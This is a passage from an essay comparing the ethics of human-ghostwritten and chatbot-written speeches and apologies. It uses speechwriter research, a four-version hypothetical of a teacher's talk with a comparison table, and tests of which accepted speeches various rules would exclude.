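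Świątczak-Wasilewska takes the other side and examines three assumptions behind the use of speechwriters, which Matthew Seeger identified in 1992: that leaders are too busy to write, that a speechwriter is an expert helper like an accountant, and that audiences know about the help. Being busy explains why leaders want help but doesn't answer the charge of deception. The comparison with an accountant is weak because people may judge a speaker's character from a speech, but they don't read a tax return for that purpose. Compton collects other comparisons for teaching speechwriting ethics, including the ghostwriter as artist and as consultant. Each makes some kinds of help sound more acceptable than others, so a comparison alone can't settle the question.

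The third assumption matters most. If everyone knows that presidents have speechwriters, a president who uses one deceives hardly anybody about who wrote the speech. But audiences may know this in general and still forget it while they listen. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites the scholar Tarver's view that most speeches would be much less effective if speakers ended by thanking their speechwriters. If that is right, human ghostwriting has a disclosure penalty too, and speakers avoid it by not mentioning their speechwriters.

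Some speechwriters acknowledge shaping how able their clients seem. Alan Perlman, whom Bruss interviewed, wrote for Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, in the 1980s. People regarded Smith as "really intellectually with-it", Perlman said, "and I helped produce that". To write for a General Motors executive who was an economist, Perlman got quick lessons from friends on the company's economics staff. Bormann's complaint fits the speeches for Smith well, because they may have described company policy accurately while giving people too high an opinion of his own eloquence.

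Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed 20 speechwriters, including several who wrote for prime ministers. Most rejected Bormann's argument, and one called it "stupid". They have an obvious interest in the answer, so their agreement is poor evidence that Bormann was wrong. The conditions they set are more useful. They thought the speaker should work with the writer and endorse every line, and some saw a problem with too little collaboration or with speeches supplied by lobbyists. A writer for a Swedish prime minister described spending "hours and hours" talking with the client. In a code of ethics adopted in 2020, the Professional Speechwriters Association calls the job "ethically fraught" and expects writers to speak truth to power. Another reply, *Ghostwritten speeches*, accepts that the ethical question is important but calls it relatively narrow, and argues that scholars can also learn from how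 writers and speakers work together.

People do sometimes condemn human ghostwriting. Physics Today's *Should reforms stamp ghostwriting out of science communication* recounts how the medical news site STAT retracted an opinion article praising drug company sales representatives. The doctor named as its author said he had neither thought of it nor written the first draft. The article also didn't disclose that he had reportedly received more than $300,000 from the drug industry, so the case doesn't show that ghostwriting alone would have led to a retraction. In WORLD's *Invisible hands*, the novelist and religious writer Randy Alcorn objects to ghostwriting itself, comparing authors who put only their own names on books that others mostly wrote to students who hand in other people's papers.

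Most of the objections to AI-written speeches also apply to speeches by a human speechwriter. A speechwriter can make a weak case persuasive, invent an anecdote, save the speaker effort and stay hidden. One commenter on TsviBT's essay made a similar point about ghostwriters, and said the problem hadn't come up before because they cost so much more than AI.

The main difference between a ghostwriter and an AI is that the ghostwriter has usually thought about the argument and can push back. But the audience can't question a hidden ghostwriter or track how often that person has been right. For TsviBT's purposes, the speaker has to answer for the speech whether a ghostwriter or an AI wrote it.

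### One talk in four versions

The differences are easier to judge if the words stay the same. Suppose the library talk contains the boiler argument and the story about the pupil, and doesn't mention what else the town could cut. The audience assumes that the teacher wrote it. It could have come about in four ways:

- The teacher wrote it from memory and a visit to the boiler room.
- A ghostwriter interviewed the teacher and wrote it, and the teacher approved every line.
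- A chatbot wrote it. The teacher had told it about the pupil, then checked the boiler claim and thought about other cuts.
- A chatbot wrote it from a two-sentence request, and the teacher read it out unchecked. The boiler claim happens to be true, but the pupil never existed.

| Objection | Teacher | Ghostwriter | Chatbot, checked | Chatbot, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can vouch for the story | No | No | No | Yes |
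| The wording may outdo the evidence | If the teacher writes well | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perhaps nobody considered the gaps | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| The speaker made little effort | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| The audience is mistaken about the author | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boiler argument is equally sound in all four versions, so a listener who has checked it should give it the same weight each time. The story deserves to be believed in the first three versions but not in the fourth.

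The ghostwritten talk and the checked chatbot talk have almost the same entries, so someone who accepts the first has little reason to reject the second. A good ghostwriter makes it less likely that a mistake reaches the teacher, but the source of the draft matters much less once the teacher has confirmed every claim. The largest difference is between the two chatbot versions.

"AI wrote this" describes both chatbot versions, so listeners who know nothing else can't tell whether the teacher checked the talk. With a ghostwriter, they can usually assume that at least one person considered whether the claims were true. That difference justifies a somewhat stricter standard at the start, particularly for the story about the pupil. The stricter standard is no longer justified once the teacher gives the pupil's name or explains how the heating works. If listeners still mark the talk down as an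 argument after that, the charge of prejudice is fair.

### The same test for an apology

Suppose that the teacher wrongly told the meeting that the librarian supported the closure, and apologizes in public a month later: "I accused you without asking you, and I am ashamed of it." The librarian already knows that the teacher made the accusation without asking, but only the teacher knows whether the shame is real.

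If the teacher wrote the apology, the teacher had to work out what had been wrong with the accusation. The librarian can treat the wording as some evidence that the teacher did so, though the apology could still be insincere.

If a ghostwriter wrote the apology, the public admission still counts, because the teacher made it and has to live with the consequences. But the wording reveals less about the teacher's feelings, and touching phrases could win more forgiveness than the teacher's remorse deserves. The lack of effort also matters in a way it didn't in the boiler example. Concealment is more serious too, because the librarian may forgive the teacher partly because of words the teacher didn't write.

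The same is true if a chatbot wrote the apology and the teacher checked it. One participant in the Japanese study by Nakano and colleagues said that even a little AI help with an apology letter would make them question its sincerity. This doubt is reasonable because AI help makes the letter weaker evidence of remorse, but it doesn't prove that the sender felt none. For example, a teacher who feels ashamed and writes badly may reject five of the chatbot's drafts before finding one that is true.

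An apology that the teacher reads out without checking it first fails on every count. The teacher may not have noticed what they are admitting. The chatbot may also have left out the worst part, such as the teacher's repeating the accusation in the local newspaper, and the librarian would notice the omission at once.

Listeners are right to judge an apology more strictly than an argument when the speaker didn't write it. But this gives them little reason to be stricter with a chatbot than with a hired writer.

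### Which human speeches would fail?

Anyone who objects to AI-written speeches can test the objection by applying it to speeches that people already accept. If the result seems absurd, the objection is too broad, or the accepted speeches are worse than people think.

A rule that speakers should use only their own words would rule out most US presidential speeches, including Washington's farewell, since Świątczak-Wasilewska names just five presidents who wrote their own. In its announcement on labelling AI text, LessWrong argues that it is enough that "someone else produced the text", which would rule out the same speeches. A discussion site can reasonably adopt that rule for members who know about it when they join, but it doesn't follow that every town meeting has the same rule.

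Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010) discusses how universities accept staff-written speeches from their presidents while punishing others for similar conduct. Part of this difference is justified, because a student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, while a president's welcome to new students isn't. But voters use a candidate's speeches partly to judge how clever and articulate the candidate is. If hidden help is cheating whenever the audience is judging ability, many campaign speeches written by human professionals are cheating too, even though people accept them.

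A rule that speeches must take effort would exclude a best man who speaks without notes and says three true things about his friend. People who admire that toast want a sign that he knows and cares about his friend, and hours of drafting are only one possible sign. A ban on speeches that persuade beyond their evidence would exclude most great orators, and probably most closing arguments in court. Few people would accept such a ban, so the objection to this kind of persuasion works better as advice to listeners than as a rule for speakers.

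The objection that hidden authorship misleads an audience expecting the speaker's own words applies to only some human ghostwriting. It would rule out a wedding toast that the best man bought from a professional and passed off as his own, but not most presidents' speeches, since their use of speechwriters is well known. Ruling out the toast seems right, or at least no harsher than what people already say about toasts from a chatbot.

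The most useful rule is that speakers must have checked what they say and be able to answer questions about it. Only the checked version of the teacher's talk meets this standard. A minister who reads out a civil servant's briefing without understanding it also fails to meet it, though parliaments tolerate such speeches. Human speechwriters may not understand the subject either. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research finding that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often known too little about the administration's policies to write about them accurately.

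Pro Rhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?* revisits an old newspaper article about whether ghostwritten speeches endanger democracy by deceiving citizens. In the article, a Washington speechwriter complains about clients like the politician Stewart Udall, who would deliver the first line or two of a prepared speech and then make up the rest. The speechwriter preferred clients who read out what they were given. But Udall's habit was probably safer than reading the script under a rule that speakers must be able to answer for their words.
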